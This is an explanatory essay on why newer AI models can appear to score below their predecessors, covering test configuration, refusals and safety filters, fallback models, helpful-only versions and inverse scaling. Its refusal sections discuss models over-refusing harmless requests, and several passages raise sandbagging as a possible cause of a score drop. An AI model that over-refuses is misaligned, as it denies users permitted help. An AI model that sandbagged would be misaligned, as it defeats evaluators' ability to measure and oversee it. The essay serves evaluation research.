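Meta changed tokenizers between Llama 2 and Llama 3. The vocabulary grew from 32,000 tokens to about 128,000, and Llama 3 put up to three digits in one token, where Llama 2 had split numbers into single digits. In Yu and colleagues' results, agreement with UMBRELA rose only from 22.0% to 23.0% with that update. It rose another 13 points with Llama 3.1, which kept the same tokenizer. Neither gain measures the tokenizer's effect, because Meta changed the training data and much else at the same time. Measuring it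 would require training two models that differed only in their tokenizers.

### Reasoning effort, token limits and tools

The reasoning effort a tester chooses can affect a score more than the model version does. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, written for Fortune, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement. The score listed for the older model, Sol, on a test of writing attacks on recently discovered software flaws rose from 5.5% in the first copy to 11.5% in later ones. OpenAI told Forlini that it might restore the lower figure because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy for Sol. Astra's 39.0% was far above both figures, but if the two models had scored closer together, doubling Sol's score would have put Astra behind.

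OpenAI reports a model's best score at any effort level, which tends to inflate the result. If five effort levels are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. The inflation grows with the number of settings. Comparing such a score with a single run of another model is therefore unfair, even if both models answered the same questions.

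A token limit can lower the score of a model that reasons at greater length. Suppose an old model can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a new one can answer 88 but uses many more tokens. If the new model reaches the limit on 12 of those 88 before it states an answer, it scores 76%. The cut-off responses are easy to identify because they stop mid-sentence and their length equals the limit. Raising the limit restores the score, but it would not help a model that takes fewer reasoning steps even when it has tokens left.

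Tools and memory can have even larger effects. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into an unfamiliar game without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard test, which deletes the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9% in a version that keeps it. If a successor scored 80% in the standard test, it would have improved by about 17 points, but comparing its score with Astra's 99.9% would suggest a drop of about 20 points.

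Changes to a test's software or content need the same care. For OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI used a dated version and only the tasks that work without internet access. On FrontierCode, another coding test, it gave Astra an additional message about writing clean code and avoiding unnecessary files. OpenAI states that it did not optimise the message for the test, and the message resembles one that Astra receives in Codex. But the message may account for some of Astra's lead over Sol on the test's main version, where Astra scored 53.3% and Sol 47.5%.

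### Configuration faults and the wrong model

Misconfiguration can lower a score without leaving any sign in the result. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because of a misconfiguration it did not describe. Astra's score on HealthBench Professional is 63.4% in the launch announcement and 64.7% in the corrected system card, while Sol's is 60.5% in both. If the announcement used the misconfigured runs, which seems likely but OpenAI does not confirm, the error lowered Astra's score by 1.3 points and reduced its lead over Sol by almost a third. If Astra's real lead had been only one point, an error of that size would have put it behind Sol.

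The company that hosts a model can also affect its answers. It may quantize the model, which means storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory and money, and too much quantization can reduce quality. It may also spread requests over different machines, which can give slightly different answers to the same question. Yu and colleagues checked for this by running each Gemini Flash model three times, and the agreement scores varied by less than 0.1 points. Short-lived hosting noise therefore doesn't explain the differences between those models, but a fault that affected all three runs still could. Failed requests can also lower scores. If 5% of requests time out and the harness records the empty responses as wrong, a model that should score 80% gets 76%.

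Sometimes the version of a model that was tested is not the version that was released. In December 2024, OpenAI's system card for o1 showed it scoring below the earlier o1-preview on several tests. Dylan Patel, a technology analyst, suspected too much quantization or a shorter thinking time. Roon, who posts as a member of OpenAI, replied that the company had run some of the tests on a checkpoint, a version saved before training finished, that was worse at following instructions. He wrote that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way".

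Thezvi objected that OpenAI had published the card as an assessment of o1 when much of it described a different and apparently weaker model. He considered this unacceptable because the tests were meant to find out whether o1 was dangerous. He also suspected that poor elicitation had lowered the scores further. He asked OpenAI which parts applied to the released model and got no substantive answer within two days, so the case for an innocent explanation depends mostly on Roon's posts. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI stood to benefit from it. One reader asked why the company did not rerun the tests on the final version, which would have settled the matter.

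Smaller mismatches are common. Ma and colleagues note that OpenAI had twice updated the model behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo by November 2023, with no change visible to the developers using it. OpenAI says in its Astra announcement that the Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from the Sol in its API. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI let Claude Opus 5 answer whenever Claude Fable 5.1 refused. Fable 5.1 scored 58.1%, compared with 60.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5, but its score includes some answers from Opus 5.

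OpenAI's Astra system card warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. It also says that graders and datasets change, so readers should not generally compare its safety scores with those in earlier cards. The safest way to compare two models is to run both again, at the same time and with the same software.

### Identical prompts and equally good prompts

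An evaluator comparing two models needs to use dated model versions and keep the questions, scoring rules, tools and test software the same. The token limit also needs to be high enough that neither model reaches it. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends publishing the exact template, the text-generation settings, the question order, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their results. Each model needs its own chat template and tokenizer, so these have to differ.

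Whether to give every model the same prompt depends on the purpose of the test. A company replacing the model in a finished product needs to know how the new model performs with the existing prompt. A safety evaluator wants to know what each model can do, and identical prompts may make that comparison unfair. People who misuse a model will rewrite a prompt that doesn't work, so the better comparison uses prompts that suit each model equally well.

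Testers can put equal effort into each model's prompt by allowing the same number of attempts to improve it. They can try the variants on practice questions and run only the best one on the real test. Choosing the best prompt on the test itself would inflate the score, as does reporting the best score from several effort levels.

Two of the comparisons above suggest how much the choice of prompt might affect the result. When both models used the older model's best prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 20.5 points below the older model, and GPT-5 Mini scored 20.2 points below on the 2019 test. When each model used its own best available prompt, the gaps fell to 11.8 and 10.7 points. About half of each gap remained, but the researchers had only four prompts in the first case and two in the second, and had not written any specially for the newer model.

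If every reasonable prompt gives the same result, the prompt is probably not the cause of a score drop. The lack of a significant difference is not enough to show this, because a small test would rarely find one. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) planned a stricter check for eight reasoning models on the US law school admission test. It used three prompts: the question with a brief introduction, detailed instructions to reason like an expert instructor, and an order to reply with only a letter. It then applied an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of more than two points. If a score drop is much larger than the margin that such a test supports, the evaluator can look for causes other than the prompt.

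## Refusals and safety training

Even with a good prompt, a newer model may refuse to answer more often than its predecessors on the subjects that safety evaluators test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra compares its models' responses to biology requests with the production filters off. On dual-use requests, which could serve either research or harm, 97.0% of Astra's responses were safe, compared with 91.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On harmless requests, Astra avoided needless refusals 97.8% of the time, compared with 98.9% for Sol. Questions that test for dangerous knowledge closely resemble dual-use requests, so a model with stricter safety training can score lower on those questions even if it knows just as much.

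### Refusals, partial answers and filters

A partial answer is harder to recognise than an open refusal. OpenAI trains its models to "safely complete" some requests, which means helping only as far as is safe. When asked what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, a model might explain the general principle but leave out the specific fix. The grader would mark this answer wrong, just as it would if the model falsely claimed not to know.

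Strict scoring rules can hide a partial refusal. On OpenAI's virology test, each question has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true one and no false ones. A model that left out one true statement because it seemed hazardous would score zero on that question, and its answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

On long tasks, one refusal can waste all the work before it. OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-5.5 on multi-step tasks and found that a high refusal rate limited its analysis of one benchmark.

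Developers also run classifiers, separate programs that screen requests before they reach the model or check what it writes. A classifier may block a request or pass it to another model. Testers can sometimes get the classifiers switched off, as SecureBio did for its capability tests of Astra, but this does not remove the refusals the model learned in training.

Refusals can also depend on who is using the model. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Approved security professionals, meanwhile, can use GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models in the same family, with fewer refusals on cybersecurity. Two testers with different accounts could therefore get different scores from the same model.

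Testers can sometimes get around a refusal by rewording the question, but a rewording that works on an old model may fail on a new one. OpenAI tested Sol and the newer Astra with a fixed set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology. Sol withheld unsafe help in 5.8% of cases and Astra in 97.3%. OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, so the comparison favors Astra. A tester who used these prompts on both models would recover far more of Sol's knowledge than of Astra's, and might mistake the difference for a loss of ability.

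### Sixteen refusals in sixty questions

The clearest example is one of the four tests that OpenAI uses for the High capability level in biology. It has 60 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, meaning things that are hard to find out without asking someone who works in the field. OpenAI built the test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has never published the questions. The threshold is 80%, which is what a group of experts scored when their most common answer to each question counted as the group's answer.

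Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% with refusals and incomplete safe answers counted as correct. On 60 questions, that works out at 38 right, 16 refused and 6 wrong. (For simplicity, "refused" here includes the incomplete answers.) There are three ways to turn these counts into a score:

refusals count as wrong: 38 / 60 = 63.3%

refusals are left out: 38 / (60 − 16) = 86.4%

refusals count as right: (38 + 16) / 60 = 90.0%

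What a safety evaluator wants to know is the score that Astra would get if it answered everything. That depends on q, the share of the 16 refused questions that it would get right:

score without refusals = (38 + 16q) / 60

Counting refusals as wrong assumes that q is 0, which is too pessimistic for a multiple-choice test because guessing alone would get about 4 of the 16 right and bring the score to 70%. Counting refusals as right assumes that q is 1, so it gives an upper bound. Leaving them out assumes that Astra would do as well on the refused questions as on the others.

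That last assumption may be wrong in either direction. Astra probably refused the questions that looked most dangerous, and these may require rarer knowledge than the rest. To reach the 80% threshold, it would need to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right. That seems modest for a model that got 86% of the other 44 right, but with so few questions, the 95% margin of error on the 86% is about 10 points either way. OpenAI treats the test as passed, which is the cautious choice, although the scores alone do not prove that Astra would pass.

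All three methods also depend on recognising refusals correctly. OpenAI uses automatic detectors, which it calls probes. If a probe misses a partial refusal, the adjusted score is too low, and if it flags a vague wrong answer as a refusal, the score is too high.

More attempts at each question could narrow the range. OpenAI lists the measure on this test for GPT-6 Sol and Luna as "cons@32", which normally means the most common answer in 32 attempts. If it tested Astra in the same way, the 16 refusals are questions that Astra usually declined to answer, and it may have answered some of them on other attempts. Those answers would be direct evidence of its knowledge, but they could be biased, because a model may answer more readily when it fails to detect the dangerous part of a question.

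### Was Astra's score a drop?

Astra's refusal-adjusted score of 90.0% is higher than those of the weaker GPT-5.6 models, so there was no drop in the adjusted scores, although its raw score of 63.3% looks low for OpenAI's strongest model. OpenAI reports that the highest adjusted score in the GPT-5.6 family was 84.1%, from Terra, the mid-sized model, so Sol scored no more than that. An updated version of Sol scored between 80% and 83%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

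How the raw scores compare is less clear. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna at 69.2% on the tacit-knowledge test and states that Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High-level biology tests, but it doesn't specify whether those scores are raw or adjusted for refusals. If they are raw, Sol must have scored above 69.2%, which would put Astra about six points or more below Sol, and Astra's 16 refusals could easily account for a gap of that size. If they are adjusted, they can't be used to compare the raw scores.

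An older predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, allows a direct comparison, because OpenAI gives both of its scores:

| Treatment of refusals | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Left out | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Counted as right | 83.8% | 90.0% |

Astra is one question behind GPT-5.4 by raw score but more than six points ahead by either of the other methods. Astra refused about 16 questions and got about 6 wrong, while GPT-5.4 refused about 11 and got about 10 wrong. These results don't prove that Astra knows more, since a model that refuses more questions has fewer chances to be wrong, but they remove any reason to think that it knows less.

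In its chart for GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed GPT-5.4's score without adjusting for refusals, and explained in the text that this was why it looked so low. Terra's adjusted 84.1% therefore appears to be a 19-point gain over GPT-5.4's unadjusted 65%, but the gain is 0.3 points when both scores are adjusted.

The larger model does not always have the higher adjusted score either. Terra had the highest score in the original GPT-5.6 release, and Luna, the smallest model, beat Sol in the August update. But the August difference was under three points, or less than two questions, so chance is enough to explain it.

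### When refusing more raises a score

Counting refusals as successes keeps evaluators from underestimating a model that refuses a lot, but it can make them overestimate the model instead. A model that refused every question would score 100%. Suppose that two models would each get 48 of the 60 questions right if they answered everything. The old model answers them all and scores 80%. The new one refuses 15, of which it would have got 10 right and 5 wrong. Its raw score is 38 out of 60, or 63%, and its adjusted score is 53 out of 60, or 88%. The new model therefore appears 17 points worse than the old one on the raw score and 8 points better on the adjusted score, although neither knows more than the other.

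The adjustment adds credit for exactly those refused questions that the model could not have answered. Its effect is therefore largest when a model refuses many difficult questions. It made a big difference to Astra's scores on some of the High-level biology tests:

| Test | Astra, refusals wrong | Astra, refusals left out | Astra, refusals right | GPT-5.6 Sol, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
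| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 55.5% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | No more than 84.1% (adjusted) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 48.0% |

(The scores with refusals left out follow from the other two.)

TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about errors in unpublished laboratory procedures. Astra's raw score is almost the same as Sol's reported score, while its adjusted score is more than 15 points higher. OpenAI warns against concluding from the adjusted score alone that Astra is far better at troubleshooting, because it attributes the very large jumps on some tests mostly to its safety training rather than to changes in capability.

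On ProtocolQA, whether Astra scores below Sol depends on how refusals are counted. Astra is two points below Sol's reported score if refusals count as wrong, and two points above it if they count as right. The test has 108 questions, so each gap amounts to about two questions. The tacit-knowledge test is the only one for which OpenAI specifies whether Sol's figures count refusals as successes, so on the other tests it isn't clear which of Astra's scores to compare them with.

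The adjustment can also create a drop when a new model refuses less. OpenAI notes that even Terra's 84.1% on the tacit-knowledge test was lower than GPT-5.5's score. It suggests that the test may be too easy to separate the models and that the difference may be noise. Refusals are another possible cause. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reported a score below 80% when refusals earned no credit. If GPT-5.5's later, higher score came from the same model and questions, credit for refusals added more than four points. GPT-5.5 also refused 8.3% of harmless biology requests, while Sol refused 1.1%. The GPT-5.6 models may therefore have scored lower partly because they answered questions that GPT-5.5 would have refused, and got some of them wrong.

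These choices can affect which tests a developer runs next. OpenAI did not test GPT-6 Luna for the Critical level in biology because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High-level tests. But GPT-6 Luna also refuses more. It refused 4.2% of harmless biology requests, and OpenAI suspects that a broader tendency to refuse explains some of its good results on safety tests. If its biology scores were raw, refusals may have lowered them and made the case for skipping further tests look stronger than it was. GPT-6 Luna is also a small, cheap model and scored more than eight points below GPT-5.6 Sol on ProtocolQA, so it may well be less capable regardless. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing both scores for each model.

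### Leaving the refused questions out

SecureBio excludes refused questions from its scores, so models get no credit for refusing. Astra set a record of 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test under this method. But it scored below Sol on World-Class Bio, another SecureBio test (61.6% to 67.6%), and slightly below Sol on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (65.9% to 66.5%).

Refusals could still explain the score drop on World-Class Bio, even though the drop remains after the adjustment for refusals. Suppose two models can each answer 68 of a test's 100 questions correctly. The old model answers every question and scores 68%. The new model refuses 20 questions, 18 of which it could have answered correctly. It gets 50 of the other 80 right, so its adjusted score is 62.5%. The adjusted score drops because the new model refused questions on which it would have done unusually well.

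The remedy is to compare the models only on questions that both answered. In the example, the old model would also get about 50 of those 80 right, and the drop would disappear. If the drop remained, the evaluator would have better reason to look for another cause. Like the paired tests for chance, this comparison requires each model's result on every question. The evaluator also has to report how many questions are left, because if the models refuse different questions, there may be few that both answered.

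SecureBio's figures came from a pre-release version of Astra that still refused some questions. Testing a version that did not refuse would be a more direct check.

### When another model answers

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had outside filters that affected its scores even more. It was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release publicly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that classifiers screened every prompt for content about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI model engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts instead. Through the API, a flagged prompt produced a refusal, and testers could choose whether to send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

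Artificial Analysis kept the answers from Opus 4.8 in its results. About 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index went to the older model, most of them science questions. The published score is therefore a blend:

blended score = (1 − f) × newer model's score + f × older model's score

where f is the share of tasks that went to the older model, and each score covers only the tasks which that model answered. At 8%, the effect is usually small. If Fable 5 would have scored 10 points higher than Opus 4.8 on those tasks, the blend understates its ability by 0.8 points.

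Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the answers from Opus 4.8 and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On the company's overall index, the two scores were nearly the same, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

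The gap of 37.6 points is the share of all the questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly in Fable 5's place, so the filters must have stopped at least that share. If Opus 4.8 got 93% of its questions right, the filters stopped about 40% of the test, and Fable 5 got about 93% of the rest right. Fable 5's 94th place is therefore almost no evidence about its knowledge of science. Fable 5 never received the flagged questions, so the 93.18% doesn't show how it would have answered them, and its failures on them can't be evidence of sandbagging.

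Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, shows how refusals can affect a close comparison. It reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself, it passed 22.8%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. Overall, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%, so the fallback roughly doubled a one-point gap. These figures are not fully consistent, because a 17.6% pass rate on 35% of the tasks would give Fable 5 an overall score of about 21%. Refusals and takeovers may have been counted differently.

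A tester could easily miss the switch to Opus 4.8, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, recorded it in a separate log and not in the answer. Anyone who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Anthropic could also adjust the classifiers at any time, so a score could change from month to month even if the model stayed the same.

Blended scores, in which an older model answers the questions a new model refuses, make large drops harder to see. If the new model became much worse at biology but the older one answered nearly all the biology questions, the published score would stay close to the older model's. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused almost all biology and cybersecurity questions, so a blended score on those subjects mostly measures Opus 4.8.

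*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that testing Fable 5 with its safeguards bypassed would not settle what it can do for its users, since the public can't use that version. That is a good reason for customers to prefer a score that includes refusals and fallbacks. But filters can fail, and someone might steal the model, so a safety evaluator also needs to know what it could do without safeguards.

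### Models that do not refuse

The usual way to find out whether refusals lowered a model's score is to test a helpful-only version. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls such models "railfree", meaning they have no system-level guardrails and no learned refusals. Switching off the filters removes only the guardrails. SecureBio tested the version of Sol that OpenAI intended to release and a railfree version made from it, so the two differ little in other ways.

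OpenAI used a helpful-only Astra for tests of the Critical level in biology, where it had deliberately trained the released model to refuse many requests. On three of the new tests, OpenAI gives scores for both versions:

| Test | Released Astra | Helpful-only Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to a human protein (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Coronavirus entry into cells (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
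| Evolution of a bacterial virus and its host's DNA (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 11.35 |

If the two versions differed only in how often they refuse, the helpful-only one would do at least as well as the released one on every test, apart from chance, but it did worse on the first. On the second, the released Astra scored just below Sol and the helpful-only version just above, so refusals may explain that tiny drop. They do not explain the third result, where both versions of Astra did worse than Sol, as did GPT-6 Sol, which scored 12.9. If the difference is more than chance, the cause is probably something the new generation shares.

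A helpful-only model can differ from the released one in several ways besides refusal. The developer may make it from an earlier checkpoint or train it further to comply with everything. That training can change how long the model reasons or how carefully it checks its work. Developers also put most of their effort into the version they sell, so the helpful-only version may be worse at using tools or following formats. A low score from a helpful-only model is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it seems. OpenAI reports the better of the two versions' results on each of these three tests, which makes sense for estimating an upper bound.

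A comparison between two generations should use the same kind of model for both. On ReproBAIT, a test in which models rebuild biological AI models from published papers, Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance. OpenAI compares this with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks, but doesn't describe that version as helpful-only. OpenAI's earlier system card reported 85% for the railfree version of GPT-5.6, possibly on a different set of tasks. Astra is 14 points ahead of the first figure and 2 points behind the second. SecureBio provides a cleaner comparison, with helpful-only results for both models on a test of evading DNA order screening. Astra scored 0.728 and Sol scored 0.726.

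Outside testers depend on the developer for versions of a model that refuse less. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received two versions of GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes one as representative of the launch model and the other as having reduced refusals. CAISI's results did not indicate a broad increase in security-relevant biological capabilities over a helpful-only version of GPT-5. But a model with reduced refusals may still refuse sometimes, which would put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage against a model that never does.

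### Ability lost through safety training

Safety training may also reduce a model's ability to do a task, not just its willingness. Researchers call this loss a safety tax, particularly when a reasoning model becomes less accurate at subjects such as mathematics after a final round of safety training. One plausible mechanism is that the training examples contain short refusals with little or no reasoning, so the model learns to reason less about everything. Testing the model on harmless questions can reveal the loss, because it should rarely refuse them.

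Counting refusals as correct answers would not adjust for a safety tax, the loss of ability caused by safety training. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 mathematics problems correctly before safety training and 74 afterwards, and refuses none. Its score after training is 74% whether or not refusals are counted as correct. Reverting to the model from before safety training would recover the six points, but instructing the finished model to answer everything would not, because it already attempts every problem.

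Astra's results don't show that safety training consistently reduced its ability in biology. If it had, the helpful-only version should have done better on all three of the tests above, but it did better on only two. This is weak evidence against such damage, because the training that makes a model helpful-only may also do damage. A clean test would compare two copies of one model, one trained on safety examples and the other on an equal amount of harmless material, with all other training the same. The harmless material is needed because any further training can weaken skills it doesn't cover.

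Developers sometimes reduce a model's abilities on purpose. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or train a finished model further to remove its knowledge of that material, a technique known as unlearning. The model then scores lower because it actually lacks the knowledge, and even a helpful-only version will do badly if its training left out the same material. A stronger model could therefore score below weaker ones on dangerous subjects while beating them everywhere else, which is also the pattern an evaluator would expect from sandbagging.

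Such a reduction removes the ability or makes it much harder to reach, whereas developer sandbagging only suppresses it during the test. Outsiders can't tell the two apart from the score alone. Further training on the removed material may show how easily the ability comes back. It helps even more if the developer announces the reduction before the tests, naming the subjects affected and the size of the expected drop, because the evaluator can then lower the baseline for those subjects and investigate any larger drop.

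## Inverse scaling and real losses of ability

A newer or larger model can also get worse at a task without anyone intending it. Sometimes the added scale causes the decline. Researchers call this inverse scaling: performance on a task falls as models grow in size, training data or training compute. In other cases, post-training improves one skill but weakens another, or teaches a model to stop working sooner.

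### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Much of what researchers know about inverse scaling in language models comes from a public contest with a $250,000 prize pool. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest, which invited people to submit tasks on which larger models did worse. Entrants showed results for OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so a task that only exploited a quirk of GPT-3 would fail. They also had workers answer a sample of questions from each winning task, because an answer key with the right and wrong labels swapped would produce inverse scaling by itself. The workers agreed with the keys on at least 98% of the questions.

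The contest drew 99 entries over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000 each. The organisers gave no second or grand prize, largely because the entries did not show convincingly that the failures would matter in real use. The organisers sorted the eleven winning tasks into four groups by likely cause.

Memorised text can override instructions. In one prompt from a task called Memo Trap, the model is told to write a quotation that ends in the word "heavy" and is given the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". It has to choose between "heavy" and "fonder". Larger models have learned the proverb more firmly and choose "fonder" more often. Most model families got steadily worse with size, and GPT-4 scored below both chance and every GPT-3 model.

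Models also learn mistakes from their training data. The Modus Tollens task states that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. It then asks whether it follows that John has no pet. It does, but people often get this kind of inference wrong, so human writing may contain many examples of the error. In most model families, small models scored near 100% and large ones near 0%. The drop is less dramatic than it looks because the correct answer to all 1,236 questions is yes, so a change in a model's usual answer is enough to make its score collapse, as in the 2023 dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers.

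A model may also do an easier task contained within the intended one. For NeQA, the entrants added "not" to ordinary questions. In one, the model must choose whether a beagle is not a type of "dog" or not a type of "pigeon". Small models can't handle the format and guess. Larger models can identify a beagle as a dog but miss the "not", so they choose "dog" and score below chance. NeQA shows that a model can score below chance without deliberately avoiding the right answers.

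Finally, worked examples can mislead a model even when they are correct. Hindsight Neglect asks whether someone was right to take a bet. In the ten examples in the prompt, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. In the last question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, and he earns the $5. His average result from such a bet is

0.06 × 5 − 0.94 × 50 = −$46.70

so he was wrong to take it. Small models guess. Larger models pick up the pattern that winners were always right, and answer yes.

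Training models to follow instructions did not reliably help. In another winning task, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including any spelling mistake. Larger models tended to correct the mistake, and this tendency was stronger in the OpenAI and Anthropic families that were further trained using human ratings.

### Curves that turn up again

Some of these trends reversed in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven tasks. The largest model had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance kept falling on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one.

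Wei and colleagues suggest an explanation that they call speculative. Small models can do neither the real task nor the easier distractor task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, so they do worse than guessing. Large models can ignore the distractor and do what the prompt asks. The results for Hindsight Neglect fit this explanation, since accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then rose sharply to 100% with GPT-4.

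The recovery was often only partial. McKenzie and colleagues point out that larger PaLM models still scored below small ones on Memo Trap, NeQA and the repetition task. Performance can also improve with size and then get worse. This happened on a task that asks models to repeat or capitalise a sentence even if it contains a command, as larger models began to obey the command.

Adding one worked example to the prompt also helped, and performance no longer fell steadily with model size on any of the four remaining tasks. When the example included written reasoning, PaLM models of every size scored almost 100% on Modus Tollens. A safety evaluator who finds inverse scaling on a dangerous task therefore can't assume that large models lack the ability, because a user might recover it by adding a single example.

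An evaluator who has only two or three models can't tell which part of a curve they lie on. A fall between two models could belong to a steady decline, the left side of a U or the right side of an upside-down U. A third model that scores lower still doesn't settle the matter, because the next one could recover. Results for InternVL3.5, a family of open models that read both images and text, show how much the choice of models matters. These are its scores on university questions about the mechanics of materials:

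| Parameters (billions) | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27.6% |
| 2 | 48.3% |
| 4 | 44.8% |
| 8 | 31.0% |
| 14 | 51.7% |
| 30 | 58.6% |
| 38 | 62.1% |
| 241 | 27.6% |

The apparent trend depends on which models are compared. On their own, the models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters show inverse scaling, the four from 8 to 38 billion show steady improvement, and the smallest and largest show no change. The percentages fit a test of 29 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of up to 18 points either way, so many of the ups and downs could be chance. The final fall, from 18 correct answers to 8, is harder to explain by chance, but it comes from a striking example among hundreds of possible ones.

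### How often larger models do worse

The contest could not show how common inverse scaling is, because entrants were looking for it. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) instead searched standard tests for it in *On the Limits of Scale*, the source of the InternVL scores. They gave 29,386 questions to 19 open models from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2) and compared every pair of models within a family on each category of question. They counted a case of inverse scaling if the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than the larger one in a category with at least 20.

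The smaller model had a clear lead in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%, while the larger model was ahead in about three quarters. When the smallest model of a family was compared with the largest, the smaller one had a clear lead in only 9 of 666 comparisons. A much larger model is therefore still likely to win in almost any category, but a modest increase in size often brings losses in a few categories.

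Some of those losses are big. In one category, where a model has to choose the piece that completes a picture, Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model got 84% right and its 30-billion-parameter model got 60%. The larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so the difference in size is smaller than it looks. But Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model, which uses all of its parameters, also scored 22 points below the smallest one. In the Molmo family, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 79.3% and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 58.7%.

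Chance probably produced some of the 375 cases, since only 133 were statistically significant even before correcting for multiple comparisons. But 13 categories showed inverse scaling in at least three of the four model families, which is better evidence of a real effect. Faulty scoring seems to have played a small part. Three of the researchers read a sample of questions that the smaller model got right and the larger one got wrong, and judged 84% to be real errors by the larger model. Most of the rest had doubtful answer keys.

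Saxena and colleagues then asked both models in each case to reason step by step. The smaller model kept a lead of five or more questions in 96 of the 375 cases, and the larger model moved ahead in 101. Some of the leads would have shrunk in any second run, because the researchers had selected cases with large gaps. In 251 cases, the smaller model was less accurate when it reasoned step by step, so the change does not mean that reasoning corrected the larger model's errors.

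The study can't show that size caused the losses, because models sold under one family name may also differ in their training data, post-training and image-processing components. Such differences would, however, make the comparisons more like those an evaluator faces, where several things change at once.

### When longer reasoning lowers a score

Developers can also increase the computation a model uses to answer, usually by letting it reason for longer. This generally helps, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which it makes performance worse. The researchers tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

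The simplest task tells the model that it has, for example, an apple and an orange, and asks how many fruits it has. In between are one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or snippets of computer code. The answer is always two. The researchers varied the amount of reasoning in two ways. They either asked for a certain amount or let the model decide, took five responses to each question, and compared the short ones with the long ones. The largest falls they describe are these:

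| Distraction | Model | How reasoning length varied | With little reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Claude Opus 4 | Both ways | Nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| Code | Claude Opus 4 | Set by the prompt | Nearly 100% | About 80% |
| Five mathematical statements | DeepSeek R1 | Chosen by the model | 70% | 30% |

DeepSeek R1's score fell the most, but its fall is also the hardest to interpret. When a model chooses how long to reason, a long response may be a result of confusion rather than its cause. R1's score did not fall this way when the prompt set the length, but Claude Opus 4's did, so the extra reasoning probably caused errors in Opus 4. Opus 4 often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

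OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and its accuracy even rose with longer reasoning when the distraction was code. But it had trouble with questions that resembled famous puzzles. One of these mentions a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models tried to solve the birthday paradox instead. Adding irrelevant statements raised o3's accuracy, apparently because they made the question look less like the puzzle.

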